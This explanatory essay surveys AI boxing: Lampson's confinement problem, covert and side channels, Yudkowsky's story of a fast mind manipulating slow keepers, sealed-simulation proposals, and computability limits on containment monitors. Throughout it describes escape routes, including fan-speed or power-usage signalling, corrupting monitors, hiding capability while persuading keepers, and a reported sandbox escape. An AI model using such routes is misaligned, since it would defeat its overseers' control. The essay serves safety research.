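# Can slower, weaker builders keep a more capable AI in a box?

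## What it means to put an AI in a box

AI boxing means running an AI inside a system that limits what it can affect and communicate. Researchers also call this containment or confinement, and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) uses all three terms interchangeably. Mild versions are common. Web browsers, for example, run each page's code in a sandbox, a restricted environment that keeps a malicious page away from the rest of the computer. AI companies also test models in sandboxes, which do not always contain them. Two OpenAI models escaped from one in July 2026 (UK Human Rights Blog, *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs*, 2026). Most writing on boxing concerns a harder case, an AI that can outthink its builders, the people who design the box and run the AI inside it.

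### What a box has to stop

A box has to stop physical effects on the world, information that leaves without permission, and tampering with the box itself.

Even if the builders give an AI no robot arms, motors or control over machinery, the computer it runs on still affects its physical surroundings. According to a summary of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) on the website of the think tank IEET, an AI could generate radio waves just by moving electrons around inside its processors. The summary suggests using a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks such waves.

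Information is harder to contain, because a box is useless if no one can read the AI's answers, and whoever reads them may act on them. LessWrong, a forum where much of the early discussion took place, therefore splits boxing into two challenges: preventing the AI from interacting with the world, and preventing it from persuading its keepers to release it.

Boxing an AI also means preventing it from tampering with the systems around it, which people often forget. Babcock and colleagues object that airgapping, or disconnecting the AI from the network, does nothing to protect the tests the builders are running, the systems that monitor the AI, or the hardware, which the AI might modify so that its changes survive a restart. If an airgapped AI has corrupted its own monitors, it is still physically confined, but the builders no longer know what kind of system they are confining.

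Boxing an AI does not change its goals, so it differs from alignment, the attempt to give an AI goals that its builders would endorse. Bostrom distinguishes "capability control", which limits what an AI can do, from "motivation selection", which shapes what it tries to do. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) includes a table of his scheme that lists boxing under capability control, along with running the AI on inferior hardware and setting triggers that shut it down. Teaching the AI ethical principles falls under motivation selection.

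Boxing is attractive because it does not require any assumptions about the AI's goals. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, compare a good box to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop under gravity when active control fails, so safety does not depend on the reactor operating as intended. This independence from the AI's goals also limits what a box can do. Moon and Varshney's system checks which actions an AI takes, but they say it does not cover truthfulness or manipulation, because judging those requires interpreting the AI's words.

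Boxing and alignment can also partly substitute for each other. Babcock and colleagues argue that an AI that had learned human values and helped its creators find and fix its bugs would not need a box. They add that developers are very unlikely to get this right on the first try. Boxing is meant for the AIs built before developers succeed.

### Lampson's confinement problem

The technical side of boxing is older than the worry about AI. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) wrote about ordinary programs on shared computers. Suppose a customer gives private data to somebody else's program, such as one that calculates taxes. If the program secretly passes the data to its owner, there will usually be no sign of it, whereas a badly done job at least leaves the customer with a wrong answer as evidence. Lampson asked how to run such a program so that it can transmit information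 only to the customer who called it.

Lampson wanted a method that would work for any program. He accepted that a confined program might stop working properly, so long as it could not leak information. The problem carries over well to AI because a solution would not require the builders to understand what they are confining.

A channel, in the broad sense used here, is any way that events inside the box can affect anything outside it. Lampson sorted the channels he could think of into three kinds.

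- **Storage channels** are places in the system that the confined program can write to and some other program can read. A temporary file in a shared folder is one.
- **Legitimate channels** are outputs the program is supposed to produce. Lampson's example is the bill for the service. The owner has to receive a copy, and the exact amount charged could encode a few bits of the customer's data.
- **Covert channels** exist for some other purpose altogether. If a program alternates between heavy and light work, other programs on the same machine slow down and speed up in step, and one of them could read the pattern.

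Security engineers now usually count storage channels as covert channels too, and the useful definition of a covert channel is one that can carry information but was not meant to. In *The AI containment problem*, Roman Yampolskiy applies these categories to AI. The text terminal through which the builders talk to the AI is a legitimate channel. The processor's cooling fan is a covert channel if the AI can control its speed, because the AI could vary the speed to send Morse code.

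Lampson's first remedy was total isolation, under which the confined program may not call any other program. He rejected it as impractical because even sharing a processor or a disk counts as a call. A looser rule, transitivity, lets the confined program call others if each one is either trusted or also confined. That still leaves the legitimate and covert channels, for which Lampson proposed masking, where the customer determines everything that goes into them. For instance, the customer works out the bill, and the owner can only accept or refuse it. For the covert channels, the supervisor (the part of the system that runs the other programs) has to enforce the customer's choice, perhaps by slowing the program down or generating pointless disk activity to hide the pattern.

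In a 1975 reply, summarised in lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded that designers can close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of performance, but that closing covert ones slows the system unreasonably. To remove timing signals, each program's clock would have to depend only on that program's own activity. Lipner was judging what was practical for a commercial computer. Builders who fear the program in their box might gladly accept a machine that runs at a hundredth of its normal speed, so his conclusion carries less weight here.

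Lampson's easier fallback was to leave the covert channels open but limit their capacity, the number of bits per second they can carry. One problem is that even a slow channel can leak a lot over time. A channel of capacity *C* that stays open for a time *T* can carry up to *C* × *T* bits, and Lampson noted that a suitable code gets a message through reliably however weak the signal, as long as it is not zero. At one bit every hundred seconds, a channel leaks about 315,000 bits in a year, or 39 kilobytes, enough plain text for a long article.

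The harm from a leak also does not scale with the number of bits. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that an ordinary program has no reason to leak the most damaging part of the data, whereas an AI that reasons about consequences can use its whole leakage allowance on that part. A single bit can reveal whether a particular person has a particular diagnosis, but only to a receiver who already knows which question the bit answers. Two copies of the same model might well share that understanding, while an AI whose only audience is a wary engineer might not. Either way, a low leakage rate is weak evidence of safety until someone has assessed what the leaked bits could do.

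### Side channels and the trusted base

Some channels are physical by-products of computing that carry information about what the computer is doing. These are called side channels. They include timing, power consumption, and electromagnetic and acoustic emissions, according to the *Side-Channel Attack* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute. An attacker usually measures them from outside a device to learn a secret key it holds. NIST's *side channel* entry describes an attacker inferring a secret this way.

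An AI box reverses the usual side-channel problem, because the AI inside may want someone to measure it. Babcock and colleagues mention an AI that adjusts its computation to shape the graph of its power usage. The AI is then using the side channel as a covert channel, so the builders have to worry about every wire and vent.

These channels are hard to find because, according to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, they are typically side effects of trusted software that is working properly, rather than results of bugs. The shared disk in Lampson's example works as its designers intended. Lampson doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system, which is an argument for building the box from very few parts.

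A box's trusted base is the set of parts that must work correctly for the box to hold. NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)* entry includes the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy. For an AI box, the trusted base must also include people, because an engineer with the right keys can open even the best-designed machine. The AI should be outside the trusted base, because if the box holds only while it behaves, the builders are relying on the AI's alignment.

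Moon and Varshney are unusually careful to list what their proof relies on. The list includes the policy that says which actions are allowed, the tools that check and compile the proof, a small piece of connecting code, and the assumption that every effect the AI can have passes through the checked interface. It rightly leaves out the AI model and its training. Much depends on the last assumption, which a flaw in the operating system or the hardware could break. Moon and Varshney leave such flaws to other safeguards, so the box as a whole still depends on the operating system and the hardware.

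### The ability gap

Lampson's adversary was a dishonest programmer, roughly as clever as the people designing the computer. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, published a short dialogue in which the adversary is an AI. One speaker proposes keeping it in "sealed hardware" with a single communications channel to its programmers. The other replies that the hardware hardly matters, because an AI that thinks "both faster and better" than a human could persuade its keepers to let it out.

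The ability gap between an AI and its builders includes both how fast they think and how well they think. Suppose an AI thinks just as well as one of its builders, but a thousand times faster. In one day, it does more than two and a half years' worth of a builder's thinking. A builder who spends ten years designing the box has done as much thinking as the AI does in its first four days, and a team of a hundred over the same ten years has done about as much as the AI does in its first year. If the contest depends on who has thought for longer, a head start helps the builders very little.

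Quality means better thinking per step, and extra time may not make up for a lack of it. A chess beginner who takes a week over every move will still usually lose to a master, because the beginner does not know what to think about. Similarly, an AI might find a channel that its builders would never have thought to look for.

The AI's advantage over its builders may also be larger in some abilities than in others. Babcock and colleagues take a list of abilities from Bostrom and match them to escape routes. An AI strong at hacking would look for software flaws, one strong at technology research might find surprising side channels, and one strong at social manipulation would try to manipulate the staff. A box that is more than adequate against one of these AIs could therefore be useless against another.

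### A box for a test and a box for good

Yudkowsky's dialogue was about people. The philosopher David Chalmers considered the machine itself and concluded that a truly leakproof system, one that let no information out, would be "impossible, or at least pointless". In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) responded by drawing on Lampson's work. He defined an AI confinement problem and proposed a protocol for a more secure box, which he hoped "might delay" the harm from a superintelligence while people benefited from it. Around the same time, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* examined confined AIs that are allowed only to answer questions, and concluded that they are safer than unconfined ones, though not that they are safe.

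Bostrom's book then classed boxing as one of several forms of capability control, which became the usual classification in the field. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to his chapter on them, remarks that boxing seems to delay the problem of superintelligence more than solve it, since someone less careful may soon build an unboxed one. Later views were more pessimistic. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), a survey by Yampolskiy, repeats the view that researchers generally think confinement is "impossible to successfully maintain".

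The word "maintain" matters there because holding an AI for a few weeks of tests is a different job from holding it permanently. Babcock and colleagues defend only temporary containment. They agree that containment "is not a long-term solution" and want to use it for testing and developing AIs that will eventually be safe without it. The survey *AI Sandboxes* (2026) similarly defines an AI sandbox as a "bounded, instrumented assurance environment", meaning a place for making reliable measurements.

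A box for testing has to keep the AI from faking the test results, and it has to be convenient enough that researchers don't break it to get their work done. It is used only for a short time, so a slow leak may never add up to much. In a permanent box, a slow leak can add up, the AI can keep looking for a way out for as long as it runs, and the staff who understood the design will eventually leave.

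Babcock and colleagues also classify boxes by cost. Light containment uses off-the-shelf tools such as firewalls and sandboxes, which they do not expect to stop a superintelligence. Medium containment keeps the cost within the same order of magnitude as working without it. Heavy containment gives up most of the AI's speed and usefulness for strong theoretical reasons to believe that nothing can get around it. Their examples include letting the AI output only a few yes-or-no answers and running it under encryption. They expect competition to make heavy containment impractical for most developers, but that forecast doesn't settle whether it would work.

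Builders who do box their AI have some advantages. They choose the hardware and can keep it slow and simple, and they control everything the AI reads. Most importantly, they design the box first, so outside experts can spend years attacking it before there is an AI to contain. But they have no opponent as capable as the AI to test it against. Babcock and colleagues cite Schneier's Law, the security maxim that anyone can invent a system "that he himself cannot break", and reviewers who are no cleverer than the builders only partly solve that problem. So the question is whether builders who finish a box before switching on the AI can contain one more capable than they are, either for the length of a test or permanently.

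## The thought experiment of slow creators and a fast mind

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with only a limited data link to their masters outside, who think a million times more slowly. Vinge had "little doubt" that after some years of their own time, the prisoner could give "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. He was answering Eric Drexler, who had argued that rules or physical confinement would let people examine a superhuman machine's results and use them safely.

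At that ratio, a year inside the house lasts about 32 seconds outside. If a master takes ten seconds to reply, the prisoner has 116 days to prepare the next sentence.

Vinge did not say what the advice would be. He also did not mention that his prisoner has an advantage, because readers who imagine themselves as the prisoner naturally picture human masters and already know what humans want to hear. An AI might have to work that out from whatever information its builders let in.

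He called this kind of mind "weakly superhuman", because it thinks faster but not better, and guessed that it would "burn out in a few weeks of outside time". At his ratio, three weeks is more than 57,000 years of thought. But he doubted that speed was the important part of the ability gap. He suggested that running a dog's mind very fast for a thousand years would probably not produce a single human insight.

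### Yudkowsky's story

In *That Alien Message* (2008), Yudkowsky reversed the roles by making humans the boxed AI and aliens the builders, who run our universe as a simulation. These humans have an average IQ of 140 on our scale, and one in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to brighten or dim, one at a time, each by a factor of exactly 256. A change reaches Earth every 1.005 seconds, and the timing lines up only on Earth. Each change is either a brightening or a dimming, so humanity receives about one bit a second.

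The humans find structure almost at once. The bits fall into groups of 32, each made of four groups of 8, and after five hours the pattern starts to repeat with small differences, like the next row of a picture. Each row has 512 cells, and the stars stop after 256 rows. One frame is therefore 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits, about half a megabyte, and takes seven weeks to arrive.

Nothing more comes for ten years. By then two theories remain: the frame is either a flat projection of objects in a five-dimensional space or an encoding of a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change step by step under a fixed rule. To avoid fooling themselves, the scientists sometimes show bright students only the first 32 rows and ask them to predict the other 224. When the second frame arrives, its first 128 bits already count against the automaton theory. After the third, the scientists have to correct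 their model, because two snapshots cannot reveal acceleration. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as the physicists expect.

Millennia later, the humans can see the senders, who are creatures with tentacles. The creatures move objects around and make signs, trying to teach the humans to say "rock". The humans conclude that the creatures are not very bright, that their universe allows far more powerful computers than ours, and that humanity is running on one of them. The humans develop a theory of alien psychology and pretend to be stupid.

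After a million years the aliens explain how to signal back. The humans spend about half an hour of alien time learning how the aliens think and persuading them to provide internet access. They then break into alien computers and trick one alien into mixing vials that arrive in the post, which produces the first of several generations of tiny machines. The story takes three alien days, or half a billion human years, from the aliens' first message to the end.

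### How fast the humans are

Half a billion years for the humans, or about 1.8 × 10¹¹ days, is three days for the aliens, so the humans live about sixty billion times faster. The ten years between frames last about five thousandths of a second for the aliens, who are streaming video at roughly 190 frames a second.

Arthur Frost adapted the story for a video in September 2024, with Yudkowsky reviewing the text, and changed the numbers. In this version, the humans work for a million years while barely three hours pass outside, and they receive the equivalent of 167 minutes of footage (100,000 frames, one per decade, played at ten frames a second). Time runs about 3 × 10⁹ times faster for the humans than outside, a twentieth of the original ratio.

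| Version | Speed ratio | Time inside during one hour outside |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge | 10⁶ | 114 years |
| Frost | 3 × 10⁹ | 360,000 years |
| *That Alien Message* | 6 × 10¹⁰ | 7 million years |

The argument holds even at Vinge's smaller ratio, where the builders' lunch break lasts longer than a human life for the AI. This difference in speed also weakens limits on a channel's bit rate, such as Lampson's fallback, because they cap how much data the AI receives but not how long it can think about each bit.

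### The argument behind the story

Without the stars and tentacles, Yudkowsky's argument looks like this:

1. Between any two actions by the builders, the AI has far more time to think than they do.
2. Whatever reaches the AI from outside carries information about the outside, and a good reasoner can extract much more of it than people expect.
3. The facts that the AI needs are simple enough to find this way.
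4. Those facts let it work out how to influence the builders while hiding how able it is.
5. The builders give it a way to reply, and they act on what it tells them.

If all of this holds, the AI can be out before the builders notice that anything is wrong.

Yudkowsky focuses mostly on the claim about extracting information. People had told him that a finite amount of data can support only a limited number of deductions. He agrees, and says that an additional bit can be expected to remove at most half of the remaining probability.

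The limit is easy to derive when every hypothesis makes a definite prediction about the next bit. Suppose the hypotheses that predict "bright" hold a share *p* of the probability. With probability *p* the star brightens, which eliminates the other share, 1 − *p*. With probability 1 − *p* it dims, which eliminates *p*. The expected share eliminated is *p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most one half, when *p* = ½. A very surprising bit can eliminate much more than half, but such bits are rare.

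Each ideal bit halves the remaining hypotheses, so thirty can pick out one hypothesis from a billion equally likely ones. A reasoner who eliminates only a quarter of the hypotheses at each step needs 72 bits, which is still a small number. The laws of physics that humans know fit in a few textbooks, while a single frame in the story, if every bit were ideal, could pick out one hypothesis from 2⁴¹⁹⁴³⁰⁴, a number with more than 1.2 million digits.

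So the limit exists, but it is too loose to reassure anyone. Yudkowsky compares it to the limit on a supernova's power output. His model of a reasoner at the limit is Solomonoff induction, a formal method that considers every computable hypothesis, gives simpler ones more weight and updates them all on each new bit. Running it would take infinite computing power, and Yudkowsky says he would bet that not even a superintelligence will come close to using its data with full efficiency. The loose limit removes one reason to think that an AI couldn't learn a lot from a little data, but it doesn't show that an AI would.

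There is some real evidence on how much people and programs can extract from bare data. Hutson (2023), in *Here's how we could begin decoding an alien message using math*, describes a method that could recover the number and size of a message's dimensions from its bits, which is one of the first things Yudkowsky's humans do. According to BBC Science Focus' *Would a modern computer be able to derive the equation E=mc2*, a Cornell program learned Newton's second law from a swinging pendulum in 2009, and an MIT program derived the laws of several simulated worlds in 2018 by watching a ball bounce in them. For both programs, researchers had picked out the relevant data beforehand.

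Two decoding puzzles resembled the story more closely. In 2022 a LessWrong user posted an unlabelled file as a supposed alien message, and readers reconstructed the short program behind it in two days. The sceptic whose argument had prompted the puzzle objected in the *Contest* thread that the file used "a trivial encoding" and that the original dispute had been about arbitrary files, which nobody designed for strangers to decode.

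The other, harder puzzle was a mock alien message by the artist Daniela de Paulis, which a European Space Agency probe orbiting Mars transmitted in May 2023. Some 5,000 volunteers extracted it from the radio signal in ten days, according to an agency report that Slashdot reposted, but nobody decoded it until June 2024, when a father and daughter found a picture of five amino acids. Even then, Gizmodo's *Father-Daughter Duo Cracks Coded 'Alien' Signal From Mars* called its meaning "a matter of debate". The solvers were amateurs, so their speed is weak evidence of what a superintelligence could do. But they found the structure long before they agreed on the meaning, and an AI would need to understand the meaning of what it observed to manipulate its builders.

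### What the story leaves untested

The humans in the story are fairly sure that they live in a simulation, but they decide not to look for bugs in it because they might crash their own universe. They get out without breaking the simulation, because the aliens connect them to a network. They do all their hacking afterwards, on alien machines that nobody built to contain anything. The story therefore has no bearing on whether a machine designed to resist tampering would withstand hacking.

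The thought experiment describes a failure by the keepers, but Yudkowsky leaves out the most important part, the words that persuade them. Role-playing experiments with human guards test that persuasion more directly.

Real builders also need not make the same choices as the aliens. They could run the AI for a thousandth of a second, freeze it, and spend a week reading the logs. At Vinge's ratio, the AI would get 17 minutes of thought for every week the builders had. This would remove the AI's advantage in speed but not in quality of thought, since an AI that thinks better might leave logs its builders cannot follow. The story can't show which advantage matters more, because its humans have both. They think faster than the aliens, and they guess that the aliens' Einsteins are about as bright as human undergraduates.

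Evidence about the creators' physics may also reveal little about their psychology. In the comments under *That Alien Message*, one reader lists what a video of a falling rock might reveal, including the planet's gravity, the density of its air, the structure of the camera and the colours its makers can see. Another replies that such facts "still radically underdetermine manipulation strategies", because many kinds of mind could evolve on such a planet. The second reader has the better case, and Yudkowsky's timeline supports it. The humans in the story work out most of the physics from four frames, about two megabytes. As a third commenter points out, they then watch a hundred thousand more frames and learn little beyond "rock". Those frames amount to over 50 gigabytes of raw video, and the humans still have to talk to the aliens before they can manipulate them.

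### Objections

Yudkowsky writes in an aside that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. A computational physicist who writes as titotal disputes this in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), mainly on the grounds that the frames are highly redundant. The viewer might learn from a second frame that objects have three dimensions, and from a third that they accelerate, but a twenty-first would add almost nothing to the first twenty.

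More footage of the wrong thing doesn't help. By titotal's estimate, two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about two trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on each with about 0.02 newtons. No webcam could distinguish the attraction from the effect of the wind. Henry Cavendish measured such a force only by building a balance with a 160-kilogram ball and a cage to keep out draughts. An AI that can only watch, however clever it is, cannot build the equipment to separate one cause from another.

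That is a strong reply to the claim about the apple, but a weaker one to the argument about boxes. Yudkowsky's story already allows for redundancy, which is why the later frames add so little. To get out, an AI needs to know about its builders, not general relativity, and every line of a conversation with them provides new and relevant information. The AI can even experiment by trying a remark and seeing how they respond. titotal also accepts that a real AI would have far more information than a few frames.

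A different objection is about computing power. In the story, the aliens' universe has much more powerful computers than ours, so one commenter argues that humans could never work out how alien proteins fold, or perhaps infer much about that universe at all. Another replies that the proteins might not use the extra power, since people predict a great deal about our own universe without the powerful computers it allows. The first commenter suspects that evolution exploits physics at every scale, so proteins are exactly where the extra power would show up, but then drops the point.

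A real boxed AI is in a similar position, since its computer is a tiny part of the world it would have to model. This makes it hard to design a working organism or machine without testing it, but it doesn't make persuasion much harder, because con artists persuade people without simulating their brains. An AI that reached a network could also borrow computers and read the results of other people's experiments, as Yudkowsky's humans do.

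The humans in the story also start with thousands of years of mathematics and physics, a planet to experiment on, and long practice at understanding one another. One commenter argues that Einstein's mind, alone on a fast computer with one frame to look at every decade, would "just go mad and die". This is probably the best objection if the AI starts from nothing. But developers no longer build AIs that way. They train large language models on vast amounts of human writing, including books on psychology and manuals on computer security, so the models have much more information about their builders than Yudkowsky's humans have about the aliens.

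Finally, the story is fiction, and another commenter warns against generalising from it, calling the difference in speed "completely unrealistic". There is a technical case for that. Cannell's *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022) points out that graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, calculate far faster than they can fetch data from memory. Cannell therefore thought it unlikely that any single brain-sized AI could be sped up much, and expected a cluster of a thousand processors to run between a hundred and a thousand such minds at human speed or somewhat faster. A group of AIs thinking at human speed would still be a formidable opponent, but it wouldn't have a century to think while an hour passed for its builders.

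A reader who defends the story says it counteracts the common mistake of treating "I can't easily think of how this could be true" as proof that it is false. Fiction can't do much more than that. The story can show that builders should not rely on containing an AI by telling it very little, but it can't show how likely an escape is.

### A world that receives no message

If the aliens had not made the stars flicker, the humans would have had no message to decode and no one to manipulate. *The leakproof singularity* (2009) reports a talk in which Chalmers proposed a similar precaution. Builders would create AIs in a simulated world and go slowly. They would send in no outside input and leave no "red pills", a reference to the pill that lets people out of the simulation in *The Matrix*. They could watch the simulation, but the AIs must never be able to discern their reactions, because an AI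 that can see how people respond can learn to manipulate them.

Cannell developed the idea in much more detail as a way of testing alignment. AIs with brain-like designs would grow up in small simulated societies without knowing they were in a simulation, and probably without the concepts to suspect it. Information would generally flow only out of the simulation. Human judges would score how the AIs treated one another, and could inspect their thoughts directly. In one proposed test, an AI gains supreme power over its world and must choose between ruling it forever at everyone else's expense and giving up its life to bring all the others back.

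This design blocks Yudkowsky's argument by limiting what the mind's data can reveal. By his own rule, a bit carries no information about something it isn't correlated with, and once a sealed world has started, nothing in it would depend on what the builders do. titotal's essay illustrates this on a small scale with pictures of an apple and of grass that it invites readers to study. The pictures are computer graphics, made by software that contains neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's. A mind that studied them for a million years could learn how the software draws apples, but it could not learn from them how real apples fall.

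However, the builders reveal something about themselves just by making the world, because they choose its laws, size and shortcuts. An inhabitant might notice that distant objects are suspiciously simple, or that some process always rounds its results to the same number of digits. These clues would probably fit many possible outside worlds, but inhabitants don't need to know who built their world to find a bug in it. People playing video games find exploitable bugs by doing strange things at the edges of the map, and curious AIs with centuries to spare might do the same. The humans in the story could have done this too, but chose not to.

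Information can also get back in through the builders' decisions. In Cannell's scheme, no AI ever sees its score, so none can learn from it how to please the judges. But the builders would drop unpromising worlds, copy promising ones and revise their designs based on the results. After enough rounds, the surviving designs are the ones that impressed the judges, and an AI that merely looks kind may impress them as much as one that is kind. Reading the AIs' thoughts helps the judges tell the difference, but only while they can understand those thoughts. A simpler risk is that someone watching takes pity on the inhabitants and sends them a message.

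Ignorance of the outside world also makes the AI less useful. Its builders could study its character or have it solve mathematical problems, but it couldn't advise them about the outside world. This matters less if the box is for testing than if it has to contain a working AI permanently.

The greatest difficulty is that the isolation has to begin before the AI learns anything. Putting a language model into a simulated village would not make it forget that computers, programmers and simulations exist. Developers would have to train a new AI inside the box, without the human writing from which current models learned most of what they know.

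## Whether computability theory makes containment impossible

Thought experiments can suggest that a more capable AI would be hard to contain, but only a proof could show that containment is impossible. In 2016, the computer scientist Manuel Alfonseca and five colleagues posted *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, which argues that "total containment is, in principle, impossible". The paper, published in a journal in 2021, offers a proof based on computability theory, the study of which problems computers can solve when time and memory are unlimited.

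### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs halt, such as one that counts to ten, and others run forever, such as one that keeps adding one to a number. It can be hard to tell which kind a complicated program is. Running it only helps if it halts, since a program that is still going after a year might stop the next day. The halting problem is to find a procedure that correctly determines, for every program and every input, whether the program halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists.

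Suppose there were such a procedure, Halt(T, I), which always finishes and correctly reports whether program T halts on input I. A programmer could use it to write another program, Contrary, which reads the text of any program P and uses Halt to check whether P halts when given its own text as input. Contrary loops forever if Halt reports that P halts, and stops if Halt reports that P doesn't. If Contrary halts when run on its own text, Halt must have reported that it doesn't, and if it runs forever, Halt must have reported that it halts. Halt is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

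In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the halting result to other program behaviour. He proved that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives a short proof, which can be illustrated with the property "prints a prime number". For any program T and input I, we can write a program that runs T on I and then prints 7. This new program prints a prime if and only if T halts on I, so a perfect checker for printing primes would solve the halting problem. The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it is under a hundred lines long, which anyone can check.

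### The proof about harm

Alfonseca and colleagues use the same construction. They call the AI's program R and its input D, which stands for the state of the world. Their proof concerns a function, Harm(R, D), that has to report whether running R on D would harm humans. Another function, Control(R, D), blocks the program if Harm returns "true" and lets it run otherwise.

1. Suppose that someone has written Harm, and that it always finishes with the right answer.
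2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and then calls HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people in a finite time.
3. Running T on I harms nobody by itself, so HaltHarm does harm if and only if T halts on I.
4. Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) therefore returns "true" exactly when T halts on I.
5. T and I can be anything, so Harm solves the halting problem. Turing proved that no procedure can, so Harm does not exist.

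To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that its program can simulate any other program, that its input can include anything such a program might read, and that its language contains at least one operation that harms humans. They conclude that the containment problem is "incomputable".

The mathematics is correct but not new. It applies Rice's theorem to safety, as researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) pointed out in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). But Alfonseca and colleagues use a demanding definition of containment. They call a machine containable if a control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise", so their box has to let every harmless program run. Lampson asked for much less, because he accepted that a confined program might stop working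 properly.

The wording became more careful between versions. The abstract of the 2016 preprint calls "such containment" impossible, which the 2021 abstract changes to "total containment". The 2021 version also adds that approximate methods might work, with "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". The Max Planck Society's press release had a less careful headline, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*.

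### One program or every program

CSER's main objection is that builders don't have to judge every program, only the one they want to run. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. According to CSER, it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle.

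Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers to show how hard the problem is, but the example supports this objection. A busy beaver is a program that halts after leaving as many marks on a blank tape as any halting program of its size can. No procedure can recognise busy beavers of every size, and in 2021 nobody had yet determined whether about 40 programs with just five internal states halt. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all of them with a computer-checked proof. So people can sometimes solve the particular cases they care about even when the general problem is undecidable, although an AI is enormously larger than a five-state program.

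However, this answer is incomplete, because HaltHarm is also one particular program, and no procedure can separate the inputs that lead it to harm from the ones that don't. The same is true of an AI that runs whatever code it reads. CSER adds that builders could design an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines, but that would be a large restriction now that AI agents routinely write and run their own programs. A better reply is that builders don't need to sort the inputs if they can prove that none of them leads to harm, and such a proof can be about the box instead of the AI.

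### Checkers that reject safe programs

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is always right, but not one that errs only by rejecting safe programs. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) gives an example. No checker can decide for every program whether it eventually halts, but a checker can decide whether a program halts within 100 steps on every input, because the program can read at most 100 symbols in that time and there are only finitely many inputs to try. If builders run only the programs that pass, everything they run will halt, but they will also reject good programs that need 101 steps.

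This means the errors in the "positive error rate" can all be false alarms. In the press release, Iyad Rahwan, one of Alfonseca's co-authors, calls the containment algorithm "unusable". But builders can use a checker that sometimes fails to reach an answer if they set a deadline and treat a missed deadline as a no.

The main difficulty is that a cautious checker may reject every system worth running. Gumbau Mezquita argues that no checker can be infallible, approve every safe system and finish in a reasonable time. Builders can give up on approving every safe system, but a checker that passes only trivial systems is useless to them. Nobody has a checker that can examine a large neural network and certify that it will never do harm, so the builders have to look for something easier to check.

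### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor watches a program run and intervenes when the program is about to break a rule, so it does not have to predict anything. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules this method can enforce. One of his examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor begins in a state called "no file read", in which the program may do anything. Once the program reads a file, the monitor switches to "file read" and then terminates the program if it tries to send a message.

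Monitors can enforce rules even when no checker can decide in advance whether a program will obey them. Hamlen and colleagues consider a rule that a program must never write to the first 512 cells of its storage, which represent a disk's boot sector, the part a computer reads when it starts up. Predicting whether an arbitrary program will ever write there is as hard as the halting problem, but a monitor can block the write when the program attempts it. This rule is useful for a box because an AI that could change the boot sector might make its changes survive a restart.

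Schneider proved that monitors like this can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens, where any violation shows up after a finite number of steps in a single run. "The AI eventually answers" is not a safety property, because however long the AI has been silent, it might still answer. "The AI's messages reveal nothing about the file" isn't one either, because whether a message reveals anything depends on what the AI would have sent if the file had been different, and the monitor has access only to what the AI did send. Builders can still prevent the leak by enforcing a stricter rule, such as "the AI sends no messages after reading the file", but this also blocks messages that would have revealed nothing.

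Builders can also change what the program sees. Hamlen and colleagues describe a folder containing a file whose existence has to stay secret. No monitor can enforce this exactly, because it would have to determine whether the program would behave differently without the file. But builders can rewrite the program so that every listing of the folder leaves the file out. They don't need to know whether the program would have reacted to the file, because the rewrite prevents any reaction and doesn't change the behavior of a program that would have ignored it.

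All this depends on the monitor being able to see the relevant events and stop the program, and on the program being unable to tamper with the monitor. Schneider warns that there may be many ways to send a message, some "buried deep within the bowels of the target", and the rule has to cover every one. A monitor also cannot prevent everything it can see. It can halt a program but cannot stop time from passing, so it cannot guarantee that nobody waits longer than ten seconds for a resource.

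Hamlen and colleagues distinguish two reasons why enforcement can fail. The mechanism may be unable to observe the crucial events, or it may lack the computing power to act on them in time. Alfonseca's theorem is about computing power, while Lampson's covert channels are a problem of observation. Even a monitor with infinite computing power would miss a signal sent through a computer's fan if it wasn't connected to the fan.

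Harm is also hard to observe. In the proof it comes from a labelled routine, HarmHumans(), which any monitor could recognise and block, but a real AI might do harm with a sentence that looks like all its others. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) propose a filter in which a judge function inspects each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. This works for any model that always finishes, and the judge only has to assess one output at a time. They acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty.

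### An unpredictable program with no output

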